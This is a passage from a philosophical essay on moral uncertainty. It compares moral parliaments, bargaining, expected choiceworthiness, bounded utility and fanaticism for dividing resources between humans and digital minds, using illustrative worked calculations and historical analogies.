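On the saturating curve, both sides prefer any human share between 0.01% and 90% to that lottery. A share of 1%, for example, gives each side at least 99% of what it values. Policy C gives humans 0.01%, the bottom of that range, so the delegates for humans would gain nothing over the lottery and would hold out for a larger share.

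Newberry and Ord's model does not determine where in the range the delegates would settle. The table shows the shares that three bargaining rules from earlier sections would give. Like the other figures for the worked case, these shares were calculated for illustration.

| How the delegates settle | Human share, saturating |
|---|---|
| Nash's rule, each theory bargaining as one party | 1.0% |
| Nash's rule, all 100 delegates bargaining separately | 3.0% |
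| Lloyd's rule (midpoint of the acceptable range) | 45% |

The first two rows differ only in their exponents. If every delegate counts as a bargainer, a theory's exponent is proportional to its number of seats, as a contributor pointed out in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an online discussion that tried to formalize Bostrom's sketch. Humans therefore get three times as much if their delegates negotiate individually as they do if the delegates negotiate as a party.

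Any deal also has to be binding. Suppose the delegates agree on a 1% human share. A delegate for digital minds who breaks the agreement and votes for policy B raises the expected impartialist value by 0.0001, and a delegate for humans who votes for policy A raises the expected human-favouring value by 0.00001. These gains are tiny, but they give every delegate a reason to break the agreement, and if all of them do, the lottery decides again. Heitzig and Simmons, in *Fair and efficient collective decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, observe that voters have no incentive to mark a compromise when a randomly drawn ballot decides, even if the compromise is everyone's second choice. They propose that voters make conditional commitments, each stating how many others must approve an option before they will approve it. If everyone is willing to approve some option on these terms,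 it wins for certain. If several options qualify, the one with the highest total rating wins, so the human share would depend on how the delegates rated the shares in the acceptable range.

The parliament works only if the delegates believe that a lottery will decide the outcome. If they knew that plurality decided, the 90 delegates for humans could vote for policy A and win. Even if they believe this, digital minds get something only if there is a deal that both sides prefer to the lottery. With linear values, no such deal exists, as in Nash bargaining from the same lottery. If the delegates then vote for their favourite policies, policy A wins by 90 votes to 10 and humans get everything, as they do under My Favourite Theory.

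Bostrom also wanted to forbid blackmail, although he had no full definition of it. Without such a rule, the ten delegates for digital minds in the worked case could threaten to vote for a catastrophe that scores −10 on the human-favouring theory. The lottery would then be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1 to humans, which is worse than getting no resources at all, so their delegates would rather accept a share of zero than defy the threat.

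### How stakes still count

The number of delegates a theory gets depends only on the credence in it. If the stakes ratio *K* rises to a trillion, the impartialist theory still has ten seats, and its preferences between deals stay the same, as in Nash bargaining. Impartialism therefore cannot dominate the decision just because its stakes are larger.

Stakes can still matter when the parliament votes on several issues, because delegates can trade influence on issues where their theory has little at stake for influence on issues where it has more. In Bostrom's example, a person with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism might give part of their income to research on preventing human extinction and otherwise live selfishly.

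Humans and digital minds could make a similar trade over Earth and space. In the earlier example, Earth has 5% of all resources but accounts for 95% of the human-favouring value. If the ten delegates for digital minds give up their votes on Earth, they lose 0.005 on their own theory and add 0.095 to the human-favouring value. The delegates for humans could give all 90 of their votes on space in exchange and still gain, because those votes are worth only 0.045 to them. But digital minds would gain from the trade even if they received only one vote on space.

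The pretence can then leave the minority with nothing in return for its votes. Suppose the delegates for humans trade 30 of their votes on space for the other side's votes on Earth. The delegates for digital minds now control 40 votes on space and expect a 40% chance of winning it. But plurality decides, so humans win space by 60 votes to 40 and get Earth as well. If the trade had been for 41 votes, digital minds would have won all of space, leaving humans with 5% of all resources instead of 100%.

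Delegates can't trade when there is only one decision with two options. The *Polymath-style attack* discussion describes a case in which option A is vastly worse than option B under one theory, but a tiny bit better under a slightly more probable theory. The parliament chooses A, which the contributor who raised the case considered a pretty terrible result. In the worked case, if the human share had to be either 1% or 90%, the larger share would win by 90 votes to ten, even though humans gain almost nothing from it on the saturating curve. Another contributor suggested having the delegates negotiate before they know which decision they will face. They could then agree to give way on some possible decisions in return for getting their way on others.

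Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments show a similar effect in simulated agents. They trained two agents, each voting on behalf of one moral theory, in versions of the trolley problem. Both agents had the same number of votes, weighted by the credence in their theory. When there was one trolley, each agent used all its votes on its favourite action, so the more credible theory won however many people were on the track. When a second trolley followed, with an unknown number of people in danger, the agents learned to save votes if the first decision had low stakes. The utilitarian agent then got its way more often as the number of people on the first track increased.

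### Compromises that expected value misses

Newberry and Ord argue that a parliament is better than MEC at finding compromises. They plot each option as a point whose coordinates are its values on two theories. Under MEC, equally good options lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the credences in the theories and the exchange rate between them.

Suppose each theory scores its own top option at 10 and the other theory's top option at 0. Let *w* be the first theory's share of the total weight, which reflects both credences and stakes. The two top options then have expected values of 10*w* and 10(1 − *w*), and at least one of these is 5 or more. MEC therefore never selects a compromise that scores 4 on both theories, whatever the credences and exchange rate. It selects a compromise that scores 6 on both only if *w* is between 0.4 and 0.6. An agent using MEC will usually choose one theory's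 top option, although many people would think the compromise more appropriate.

The parliament chooses the second compromise more often. If the credence in the first theory is 0.65, the lottery is worth 6.5 on the first theory and 3.5 on the second. The delegates could agree to cast 70 ballots for the compromise and 30 for the first theory's favourite, which would raise these values to 7.2 and 4.2. The compromise then wins under plurality rule. Whatever the exchange rate, it gets most of the ballots under any efficient deal that both sides would accept, as long as the credence in each theory is between 0.3 and 0.7.

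But proportional chances voting does not help an option that scores only 4 on both theories. When the two theories have equal credence, the lottery has an expected score of 5 on each, so delegates who maximize expected value would reject the option. Newberry and Ord note that some versions of the parliament could choose such options. Their preferred version could do so only if the delegates disliked risk.

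Ecoffet and Lehman also tested whether agents would compromise without negotiating. The agents could let a trolley hit a large group, push one man in front of it, or divert it towards two people. Diverting it was the second-best option under both theories, but the agents almost never chose it. They began to choose it occasionally when they were trained without knowing which theory their opponent represented. This suggests that proportional voting power alone does not produce compromise, and that Newberry and Ord's parliament depends heavily on its negotiating stage.

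### MEC as a parliament without deals

Newberry and Ord also describe other procedures as parliaments with different rules. My Favourite Theory gives absolute power to the party with the most delegates. Choosing the option most likely to be right is like approval voting, where delegates can support as many options as they like. MEC is like range voting, where each delegate scores every option and the highest total wins. In both of these voting systems, the delegates cannot make deals or vote strategically.

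On this description, delegates for a theory with larger stakes can give larger scores. Suppose the 100 delegates score policies A, B and C on the saturating curve. With *K* at 1, A gets a total of 90, B gets 10 and C wins with 91. With *K* at a million, A still gets 90, but C gets 9,999,081 and B wins with 10,000,000. Impartialism still has ten delegates, but each of them can give an option up to a million points, while a delegate for humans can give at most one. Requiring every delegate to score their worst option at 0 and their best at 1 gives the same result as range normalization.

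The ban on strategic voting is essential. Heitzig and Simmons point out that strategic voters under range voting almost never have a reason to give any score but the lowest or highest. With *K* at 1, the 90 delegates for humans could give policy C zero instead of their honest score of 0.9, and policy A would win easily.

Newberry and Ord acknowledge that the idea of a moral parliament may add little of substance if every procedure can be redescribed as one. But the redescription makes the procedures easier to compare and lets philosophers draw on what political theorists know about voting rules.

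### Cycles and the size of the agenda

Majority votes can produce the same kind of cycle as narrow normalization. Newberry and Ord consider this a major theoretical defect of their approach and illustrate it with three equally credible theories. The table adapts their example to human and digital shares. The first theory holds that rough parity invites conflict, the second is impartialist, and the third is egalitarian.

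| Division | Conflict-averse theory | Impartialist theory | Egalitarian theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans get everything | Best | Worst | Second |
| Digital minds get 99% | Second | Best | Worst |
| Each side gets half | Worst | Second | Best |

If the parliament compares only two divisions at a time, its choices form a cycle. Two-thirds of the delegates prefer giving humans everything to giving digital minds 99%, two-thirds prefer giving digital minds 99% to an equal split, and two-thirds prefer an equal split to giving humans everything. The worked case has only two theories, so it avoids such cycles.

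The parliament also shares Nash bargaining's problem of small worlds. Separate votes can lead to a series of decisions that is worse on every theory than another available series, but nobody could work out the result of a single vote on every choice in a person's life. Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense and convening the parliament for decisions with clear options and significant moral stakes. This is workable, but in the Earth and space example, the choice between one vote and two could change the human share from 5% to 100%. Newberry and Ord think that almost any procedure that avoids fanaticism will have a defect of this kind.

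The model also lacks a rule for what the parliament may vote on. This could matter if an AI system used a moral parliament to make its decisions, as *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) suggests, while cautioning that a parliament would not guarantee that the system benefits humans. A contributor to the *Polymath-style attack* discussion reports a problem that two workshops failed to solve. If the system is designing its successor, a majority of delegates can vote for one that represents only their own theories. In the worked case, the 90 delegates for humans could permanently exclude the ten for digital minds, or the reverse could happen if the credences changed. Believing in the lottery gives delegates some reason to agree in advance never to do this, since any of them might be the ones excluded. But delegates who expect their theory to gain little from negotiation might still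 refuse to agree.

### Parliaments in software

Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* lets users fill a parliament with delegates for different worldviews and see how it would divide money between hypothetical charitable projects. Each worldview has scores for how much it values things like animals, future people and avoiding risk. Users then choose a rule for combining the delegates' judgements.

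Members of the effective altruism movement try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Rethink Priorities modelled the movement as a parliament based on a 2019 survey, with utilitarians making up two-thirds of the delegates. In *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues used a version of the tool to divide a COVID-19 budget among five projects, with six worldviews equally represented.

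| Rule | Effective altruism parliament | COVID-19 parliament |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Reducing global catastrophic risks | No result, because all worldviews tie |
| MEC | Shrimp welfare and AI risk | Vaccine research only |
| Approval voting | A wide spread of projects | Vaccine research and outreach |
| Proportional shares or Nash bargaining | The widest spread | A wide spread, with nothing for enforcing mask rules |

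Within each column, only the rule changes from row to row, while the delegates and their values stay the same. Under MEC, the whole COVID-19 budget went to vaccine research because two of the six worldviews favoured it so strongly. When each worldview controlled its own share of the budget, those two could direct only a third of the money.

In *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments*, Davis (2025), who runs Rethink Priorities, reports even larger differences. With the same moral and factual assumptions, the choice of rule could send at least 75% of the money to any one of global health, animal welfare or catastrophic risks. Adding one pest-control project to a list of nine projects also changed the results substantially under the Borda rule, which awards points according to each delegate's ranking.

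Rethink Priorities also tested how the rules respond to stakes by making one project, a campaign to raise awareness of existential threats, ten times as large. MEC and Nash bargaining then favoured the project, but approval voting did not. The change made the project better than its rivals according to many worldviews, whereas raising *K* changes no theory's preferences, so the result does not show that stakes can dominate a Nash bargain.

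These results show how much the outcome depends on the rule, but they do not test Newberry and Ord's proposal, proportional chances voting, which is not among the eight rules that Clatterbuck and colleagues describe. To program it, someone would have to specify how hard the delegates bargain, and Davis sees no settled answer. Delegates for a theory that demands nearly all the resources might bargain like tough coalition partners, or they might refuse any compromise, like terrorists. If the ten delegates for digital minds refuse to compromise, no deal is possible in the worked case, and the other 90 delegates give humans everything.

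## Bounds, risk aversion and the cost of limiting stakes

Bargaining and voting avoid swamping by ignoring the stakes ratio *K*. Someone who thinks that *K* is real, and that high stakes should count for something, may prefer to keep MEC and limit how much high stakes count. MacAskill and colleagues expect that whatever solves the problem of fanaticism under ordinary risk will also solve it under moral uncertainty. Baker reviews the main proposed solutions and doubts that any of them carries over that easily.

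### Bounded value

The simplest way to prevent any theory from having astronomical stakes is to require that the value of every option lie between fixed limits. But as Baker points out, some credible theories, such as total utilitarianism, have no upper limit on value. One could devise a version of total utilitarianism on which value levels off, but that would be a rival theory, and a decision-maker who adopts it will still have some credence in the unbounded one.

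Suppose that 0.09 of the 0.1 credence in impartialism goes to a bounded version with the same stakes as the human-favouring theory, and the remaining 0.01 stays with the unbounded version. With linear values, the *K* at which humans lose everything rises from 9 to 81, but a large enough *K* still leaves them with nothing. (This calculation and the others for the worked case are illustrative.)

A more ambitious argument is that rational people must have bounded preferences, and that a theory's values are the preferences it would be fitting to have if the theory were true. Baker replies that it seems perfectly rational to value each extra happy day as much as the last. Anyone who is even unsure whether this is rational can't rule out unbounded theories.

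### Risk aversion

In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, a risk-averse person gives good outcomes less weight than their probabilities. The calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the chance of getting at least that much. If the function squares the chance, a coin toss for 10 or nothing is worth 2.5 instead of 5.

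This makes compromise attractive even when values are linear. Take a division whose impartialist value, *K*(1 − *h*), is larger than its human-favouring value, *h*. Its risk-weighted value is

*h* + 0.01 × [*K*(1 − *h*) − *h*],

because the squared credence in impartialism is 0.01. When *K* is between about 4.3 and 99, the best division is the one that makes the two values equal, which gives humans *K*/(*K* + 1) of the resources, or 98% when *K* is 50. Above 99, humans get nothing. (Unlike MEC, this rule compares levels of value as well as gaps, so the result assumes that the worst division is worth zero on both theories.)

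A more cautious function would raise the limit of 99 without removing it. Baker describes a dilemma. If the function never reduces a positive probability to zero, large enough stakes will still outweigh everything else. If it does, it treats a lottery with a tiny chance of doom and a near-certainty of a penny as a sure gain. Rounding down wouldn't help in the worked case anyway, since nobody would round a credence of 0.1 to zero.

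### Bounded utility

Orthodox decision theory represents risk aversion with a curved utility function, and Baker finds this remedy more plausible. The decision-maker converts choiceworthiness into utility and maximizes the expected utility. Theories can keep their unbounded values, because only the utility has a ceiling. The example in the paper is

*U*(*x*) = 100 × tanh(*x*/100),

which is almost equal to *x* when *x* is small and levels off at 100.

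| | Moderate theory | High-stakes theory |
|---|---|---|
| First option | 10 | 5 |
| Second option | 5 | 1,000,000 |

With a credence of 0.99999 in the moderate theory, the second option wins under MEC by about 15 to 10. After conversion into utility, the first option wins by 9.97 to 5, which is the sensible result.

With the worked case's credences of 0.9 and 0.1 and the same bound, the second option wins again, by 14.5 to 9.5. It is about 95 units of utility better than the first option on the high-stakes theory and 5 units worse on the moderate one. That ratio of 19 to 1 exceeds the 9 to 1 ratio of credences in favour of the moderate theory. The bound would have to be below about 49 to reverse the result, whereas half a million would have been low enough at the original credences. A bound therefore limits swamping only if it is low compared with the ratio of credences, so it has to be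 lowest for the theories that are hardest to dismiss. If policies A and B are the only options in the worked case, the bound must be below about 9 times what is at stake on the human-favouring theory.

A low bound on utility can make very different stakes count almost equally. Suppose that 100,000 units are at stake on one theory and 10,000 on another, with credences of 0.49 and 0.51 respectively. The first theory should presumably prevail, but the bounded function converts both amounts to a utility of about 100, so the second prevails because its credence is slightly higher. Baker notes that a different function would fix this case but fail in some other one.

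Bounded utility has a stranger effect when resources are divisible. The table shows the linear version of the worked case with the bound of 100 applied.

| Stakes ratio (*K*) | Human share under MEC | Human share with utility bounded at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 70% |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 99.9% |

Once digital minds have produced several hundred units of value, utility is so close to its ceiling that further units add almost nothing. When *K* is a million, producing that much takes less than 0.1% of the stock of resources. So beyond a certain point, the better digital minds are at turning resources into well-being, the fewer resources they get. The division also depends on whether welfare that already exists counts toward the total. If it does, and a distant galaxy already contains 1,000 units of digital welfare, impartialist utility is near its ceiling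 before any resources are divided, and at a *K* of 100 humans get everything instead of nothing.

Baker also objects that someone who takes moral uncertainty seriously should be unsure whether to be risk-averse about morality, and therefore unsure whether to use MEC or bounded utility. As the stakes on a theory grow, the gap between the options grows without limit under MEC but barely changes under bounded utility. MEC's verdict could therefore swamp that of bounded utility when the two approaches are weighed against each other. One could block this by holding that people ought to follow the correct decision theory whatever they believe about it, a possibility the paper leaves open.

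### Ruling theories out

Under knowledge-first decision theory, people may ignore a possibility they know to be false, even if they still have some credence in it. This deals with Pascal's mugger, since most people know that a stranger in the street has no godlike powers. But Baker denies that anyone knows that every high-stakes moral theory is false. Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe, for example, defended absolute prohibitions, and it would be overconfident to claim to know that they were wrong.

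Amplified versions of a theory, which differ only in how much is at stake, are even harder to rule out, because the same arguments support them all. Suppose someone rejects as fanatical every version amplified by a factor of a million or more. They would probably also have rejected a version amplified by very slightly less, even though it is not fanatical by their own standard. Their judgement could so easily have been wrong that it is too unreliable to count as knowledge.

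### Desires in place of values

Makins blames the numbers that MEC averages. Decision theory usually works with what a person wants, whereas MEC uses the values that moral theories assign, and some of those values are enormous. Makins proposes asking how much the decision-maker would desire each option if a given theory were true, then averaging those desires, weighted by credence in each theory. Desires can reflect self-interest as well as morality. Instrumental rationality, which concerns how well people pursue the ends they have, doesn't require desires to grow in proportion to the stakes.

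The lottery winner had a credence of 0.4 in an impartial theory, and a gap of 990 settled the matter in favour of the malaria charity. Suppose the winner would want to help the family 20 units more than the charity if the family-oriented theory were true. The family then gets the money unless the winner would want to help the charity by a margin of more than 30 units if the impartial theory were true.

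The proposal also has the advantage of covering theories that assign no values to options. For example, someone can imagine that the Ten Commandments are the whole of morality and consider what they would then want. Another advantage is that it replaces comparisons between theories with comparisons between one person's desires. Richard Bradley has argued that desires under different suppositions can't be compared. Makins answers with Bradley's own example of someone who wants to go to the beach if it's sunny but not if it rains, which seems to involve comparing desires under different suppositions.

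Whether swamping disappears depends on how strong the decision-maker's desires are. In the worked case, *K* becomes the ratio between two desires, and with linear values the threshold is still 9, so a decision-maker who would care ten times as much about the division if impartialism were true gives humans nothing. Makins accepts that swamping persists for people with extreme desires, and also if moral judgements always provide overriding motivation, but sees little wrong with this, because it seems reasonable for a desire that strong to dominate someone's choice.

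This is a fair account of instrumental rationality, but it is less useful to a conscientious person who wants to know how strongly the claims of digital minds ought to move them, because the rule needs that answer as an input. Under the rule, whether swamping occurs depends on the agent's desires. If those desires track the stakes, as a conscientious person's might, the rule leads back to MEC. It also lets a human decision-maker's self-interest count in favour of humans whichever theory is true.

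### Credences that depend on context

Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, adjust the credences but not the values. They study AI systems that combine several moral theories and argue that a theory deserves less weight where circumstances make its evaluations unreliable, for example when a machine has too little time to predict consequences. They adjust the credences separately for each action, so the same theory can have different credences for different options.

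Suppose predictions about digital welfare are so poor that the decision-maker multiplies the credence in impartialism by 0.1 when evaluating policy B, then rescales the credences to sum to 1. The credence in impartialism for that policy falls to about 0.011, and the *K* at which B beats A rises from 9 to about 82. As before, the threshold moves but does not disappear. Szabo and Modgil leave the question of fanaticism to future work.

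They do prove that such adjustments can make MEC violate the weak Pareto principle, which requires that an option better than another on every theory also rank higher overall. Their example is a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital. The left room contains scarce insulin that could save many people, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. The robot has a credence of 0.6 in act utilitarianism, which evaluates each action by its consequences, and 0.4 in a two-level version that calculates consequences only when no rule applies.

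| | Left room (insulin) | Right room (patient) |
|---|---|---|
| Value on act utilitarianism | 1 | 0 |
| Value on two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 3 |
| Adjusted credence in act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 0.13 |
| Adjusted credence in two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 0.87 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 2.2 | 2.61 |

The robot goes to the right-hand room even though the left-hand room is better on both theories. It has too little computing power to calculate reliably, but the two-level theory has a simple rule about saving lives that covers the right-hand room. That theory therefore gets most of the weight in evaluating that room, and because it assigns higher values to everything, the right-hand room scores higher.

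Szabo and Modgil think this is less alarming than it looks, because it is a form of Simpson's paradox. In their account of admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, women had a higher admission rate than men in each department but a lower rate overall, because they applied more often to the departments that were hardest to get into. The comparison explains the arithmetic but does little to justify what the robot does. The departmental figures are the better guide to whether Berkeley treated women unfairly, and the agreement between the theories corresponds to those figures. A utilitarian who distrusts a prediction can also allow for that within the theory, by assigning probabilities to the possible consequences.

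### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Limits on stakes keep causing trouble for a general reason. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) develop an argument from Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers a series of trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability of getting them by a tenth of a percent. The first trade gives a 0.999 probability of ten years, and the second gives a probability of about 0.998 of a hundred years.

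| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 10<sup>1,000</sup> | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10<sup>10,000</sup> | 0.000045 |
| 50,000 | 10<sup>50,000</sup> | less than 10<sup>−21</sup> |

Every trade looks like an improvement, but the person who accepts all 50,000 has swapped a certain year for almost certain death that night. A rule for ranking such prospects must have one of three features:

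- It is reckless: any sure thing, however good, is worse than an arbitrarily tiny chance of some sufficiently large gain.
- It is timid: at some point, no increase in the payoff, however large, can make up for a tiny fall in its probability.
- It is intransitive: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

MEC is reckless if any theory in the calculation has unbounded value, and bounded utility is timid. The rules that ignore *K* have a problem similar to timidity. Under Proportionality, if the credence in impartialism falls from 0.1 to 0.0999, the digital share also falls, and no increase in the stakes can restore it.

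Timidity has consequences that are hard to accept, even though it sounds like ordinary prudence. Suppose that on some timid rule, a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number. Start with a 10% chance that a rescue takes place and saves 1,000 people. Then improve the rescue so that, if it takes place, it has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 people and a 1% chance of saving only 999. That is surely better. Improve it again, with the same odds, so that it saves either 100,000 people or 998. After a thousand such improvements, the rescue saves either 10<sup>1,003</sup> people or nobody, which amounts to a 9.9% chance overall of saving a vast number. Anyone who accepts the timid rule has to say that at least one of these steps was not an improvement, or else give up transitivity.

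Timid rankings can also depend on events that nobody can influence, as with the distant galaxy in the worked case. They can still favor long shots, too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite disprove a conspiracy theory on which the past was terrible. If value is bounded and the past was good, the world is already close to the upper bound, so further benefits add little value. A policy that helps a few people only if the conspiracy theory is true can then be better than one that helps everyone only if it is false, even though the theory is almost certainly false.

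Recklessness has its own problems. One arises in the St Petersburg gamble, which offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on without end. For a reckless person who maximizes expected value, the gamble is better than every prize it can give, so they would trade any prize they won for another try. Beckstead and Thomas show that similar gambles exist for reckless rankings generally, given a weak dominance principle. They also argue that the reckless will value any chance of an infinite payoff above any finite good. A reckless civilization could then spend nearly all its resources on research into infinite value, even as it became more and more certain that the research would fail.

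Intransitivity permits cycles like those that narrow normalization and majority voting can produce. Beckstead and Thomas do not favour it, but they accept that their argument could reasonably make someone more confident in it.

A morally uncertain person may not be able to be timid. Harsanyi's theorem, which also counted against Nash bargaining, applies if the person and their theories all maximize expected utility. It implies that anyone who prefers whatever is better on one theory and no worse on the rest must maximize a weighted sum of the theories' utilities, with a positive weight for each. If one of those utilities is unbounded, so is the sum, and the person is reckless. This holds whatever the size of the weights, so the argument does not depend on any assumption about *K*.

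Bounded utility avoids this conclusion only by rejecting some options that are better on one theory and no worse on the other. For example, with the human share fixed, the remaining resources could produce either 500 units of digital welfare for certain or a 50% chance of a million. The two are equally good on the human-favouring theory, but the gamble is 1,000 times better in expectation on the impartialist one. With the bound of 100, the sure thing has a utility of almost 100 and the gamble only 50, so the decision-maker rejects the gamble.

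### The case for accepting fanaticism

Some philosophers, including Wilkinson (2020) in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, conclude that the reckless option is the least bad. Wilkinson argues that opponents of fanaticism must turn down attractive trades, and must also either rank pairs of lotteries with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. He adds that their rankings will depend on remote events, including what happened in ancient Egypt, and that they will often refuse to rank lotteries the way they already know they would if they learned more. The Egyptian example comes from population ethics, where critics of the Average View object that it makes the value of having a child today depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, also by Wilkinson, defends the argument about remote events against objections from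 Jeffrey Russell and Zachary Goodsell.

*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney, 2023) is more guarded. It shows that a completely general opposition to fanaticism conflicts with three plausible principles: that rankings contain no cycles, that a minimal form of dominance holds, and that there is always a possible better outcome and a possible worse one. A *Summary* of the paper explains how the cycle arises. The anti-fanatic always prefers improving every outcome to moving a little probability to an astronomically better one. After enough such choices, they hold a prospect they consider worse than the one they began with. A positive case for even a weak version of fanaticism requires more contentious assumptions.

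Fanaticism would be hard to live with. Baker observes that searching for theories with ever higher stakes would become a top priority, and would soon lead from philosophy into comparative religion and mysticism. Fanaticism also would not reliably favour digital minds, because the theory that favours humans may have the higher stakes.

In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, a 2024 blog post, Schwitzgebel rejects the demand to choose among the three. He argues that formal decision theory is a tool people managed without for most of history, and that they can stop using it if it leads to paradox when values are huge. This position is harder to dismiss as evasion because all of the formal answers have uncomfortable implications.

 

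But putting the tool down leaves someone who has to divide resources without guidance at exactly the values of *K* where guidance matters most.

### Plans that are worse on every theory

Refusing to compare stakes between theories avoids the question of large stakes, but Gustafsson argues that this has a drawback too. The argument that led him to give up My Favourite Theory also applies to choosing the option most likely to be right, to range normalization and to narrow variance normalization.

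In the earlier example, a paper raised a person's credence in one of two equally credible theories to 0.6. The person then chose between a gamble, worth 5 on the favoured theory and 1 on the other, and a safe option worth 4 on both. With only two options, variance normalization makes the gap between them the same size on both theories, so the person follows the favoured theory and gambles, whichever theory the paper favours. If *ε* is the rise in credence, gambling each time has an expected value of 3 + 4*ε* on each theory, which is less than the 4 from always choosing the safe option when *ε* is below 0.25.

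The policies from the worked case show how much value can be lost by limiting stakes. Assume the saturating curve, and that the two theories start with equal credence before a paper raises the one it supports to 0.6 and lowers the other to 0.4. The choice is between A and C if the paper supports the human-favouring theory, and between B and C if it supports impartialism. Narrow normalization selects A in the first case and B in the second. Before the paper arrives, this plan has an expected value of 0.6 on both theories. Choosing C in both cases is worth 0.9 on the human-favouring theory and 0.9999 on the impartialist one.

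Gustafsson gives a second version of the case because it may seem contrived that the paper's conclusion changes which options are available. In this version, a separate coin toss decides which theory the gamble suits. The gamble is now worth 7 on that theory and 1 on the other, and the safe option is worth 6 on both. Someone who follows the more credible theory gambles only when the gamble suits that theory. This plan is worth 5 + 3*ε* on each theory, or 5.3 if *ε* is 0.1, which is still less than the 6 from playing safe.

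He considers several replies. The person could make a plan at the start and stick to it, which would rule out always gambling. But then they would have to ignore the moral evidence in the paper, and it is unclear why a plan made before reading it should have special authority over later choices. A moral parliament that met before publication could agree on the safe plan, but it would face the same question once the credences had changed.

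Another reply is to evaluate each plan using the plain 50% chance that the paper supports a given theory, instead of the higher chance that it does so if that theory is true. On that test, always gambling in the first example is worth 5 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 3, so the reply doesn't rescue the plan. The reply is meant to replace the principle behind the objection, but Gustafsson answers that the replacement would also count against MEC, even when the theories can be compared perfectly well. In his example, the favoured theory reaches a credence of 0.75. One option is worth 5 on that theory and 1 on the other, while the alternative is worth 2 and 6. MEC selects the first option, by 4 to 3, but with plain 50% chances the plan of choosing it looks worse, by 3 to 4.

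A defender of normalization could instead calculate the variance over more options than those at hand. Including every plan available at the start avoids the problem in the example, but makes a choice depend on options that are no longer possible. Including all possible options requires weighting them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest using prior probabilities, but Gustafsson finds it implausible that what a conscientious person should do now depends on these. If one accepts such a prior, though, normalizing over all possible options escapes the argument, because it fixes a single exchange rate between the theories for every decision.

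If MEC uses the same *K* throughout, it never selects a plan that is worse than another available plan on every theory. A universal scale of value would supply such a *K*, but Gustafsson sees no reason to have more credence in one version of utilitarianism than in an amplified version, so the choice of *K* would still be arbitrary. He suggests that MEC might nevertheless be the best approach, since even an arbitrary exchange rate keeps a person's choices consistent. In the linear version of the worked case, a decision-maker can pass his test by always using a *K* of 8, which gives humans everything, or by always using a *K* of 10, which gives them nothing.

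## Whether protecting human-favouring views is fair to digital minds

Limiting the influence of a theory with enormous stakes can look like a neutral precaution. If impartialism is true, though, those stakes are the welfare of digital minds, and a decision-maker who discounts the stakes discounts the minds too. Suppose, as in an earlier estimate, that the whole stock of resources could sustain digital minds with the welfare capacity of a trillion humans. Proportional division gives humans 90% of the stock, so the world would lose digital welfare equal to that of 900 billion people. (These figures and the other calculations below are illustrative.)

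As Sepielli pointed out, nobody can wrong a moral theory. People can wrong digital minds, though, so a procedure that gives theories equal influence may protect opinions to the detriment of the beings those opinions are about.

Shulman and Bostrom have a related worry that methods giving equal say to different individuals' preferences might give a digital thermostat as much weight as a complex mind. Weighting individuals by their bargaining power would avoid this, but they think it comes too close to "might makes right", and it offers no guidance to people who want to help the vulnerable. When one person's moral theories bargain with each other, their influence comes from that person's credence in them, so a weak group does not lose out merely because it is weak. But power can still affect the outcome through the disagreement point, as when humans keep everything in the bargain because they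 owned it first.

### What excluded groups would have received in the past

In 1939 the pollster Roper asked 5,146 Americans where Black people should be free to live. Schwartz (1967), in *Trends in White Attitudes Toward Negroes*, reports that only 13% said Black people should be able to live wherever they wanted. Another 41% wanted laws confining them to certain districts, and 42% preferred an unwritten understanding backed by social pressure.

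Although a poll result is not a person's credence, suppose a white American deciding this question had a credence of 0.13 in racial equality and 0.87 in a view that favoured white people. Under My Favourite Theory, narrow variance normalization or the moral parliament, the restrictions would have stayed. A lottery weighted by credence would have given Black Americans a 13% chance of living where they liked. Under MEC, they would have had that freedom if the stakes were more than about 6.7 times as large on the equality theory as on the other view. That seems likely, since losing access to most neighbourhoods is far worse than having an unwanted neighbour. MEC's sensitivity to stakes, which endangers humans in the worked case, would therefore have protected Black Americans.

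Proportional division does better when people are dividing something like money. Non-white people made up about a tenth of the US population when Schwartz was writing. Even if the white-favouring theory's representative spent its whole 87% on white people, the equality theory's representative could use its 13% to give non-white people a tenth of the total, which is an equal share per person. A 13% credence was enough for this because the group was so small.

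In Switzerland, 66.9% of male voters rejected women's suffrage in 1959, and 65.7% approved it at the federal level in 1971, according to the Library of Congress' *50 Years of Women's Suffrage in Switzerland* (2021). If someone in 1959 had divided voting power using credences that matched that year's result, the equality theory's representative would have controlled 33.1% of it. Even if the representative had given all of that to women, who were half the population, each woman's vote would have counted about half as much as a man's. That would have been unfair, but less unfair than having no federal vote for another 12 years. Digital minds could fare worse under this rule than Swiss women would have, because on the impartialist theory they have a claim to nearly everything, and a 10% share would leave most of that claim unmet.

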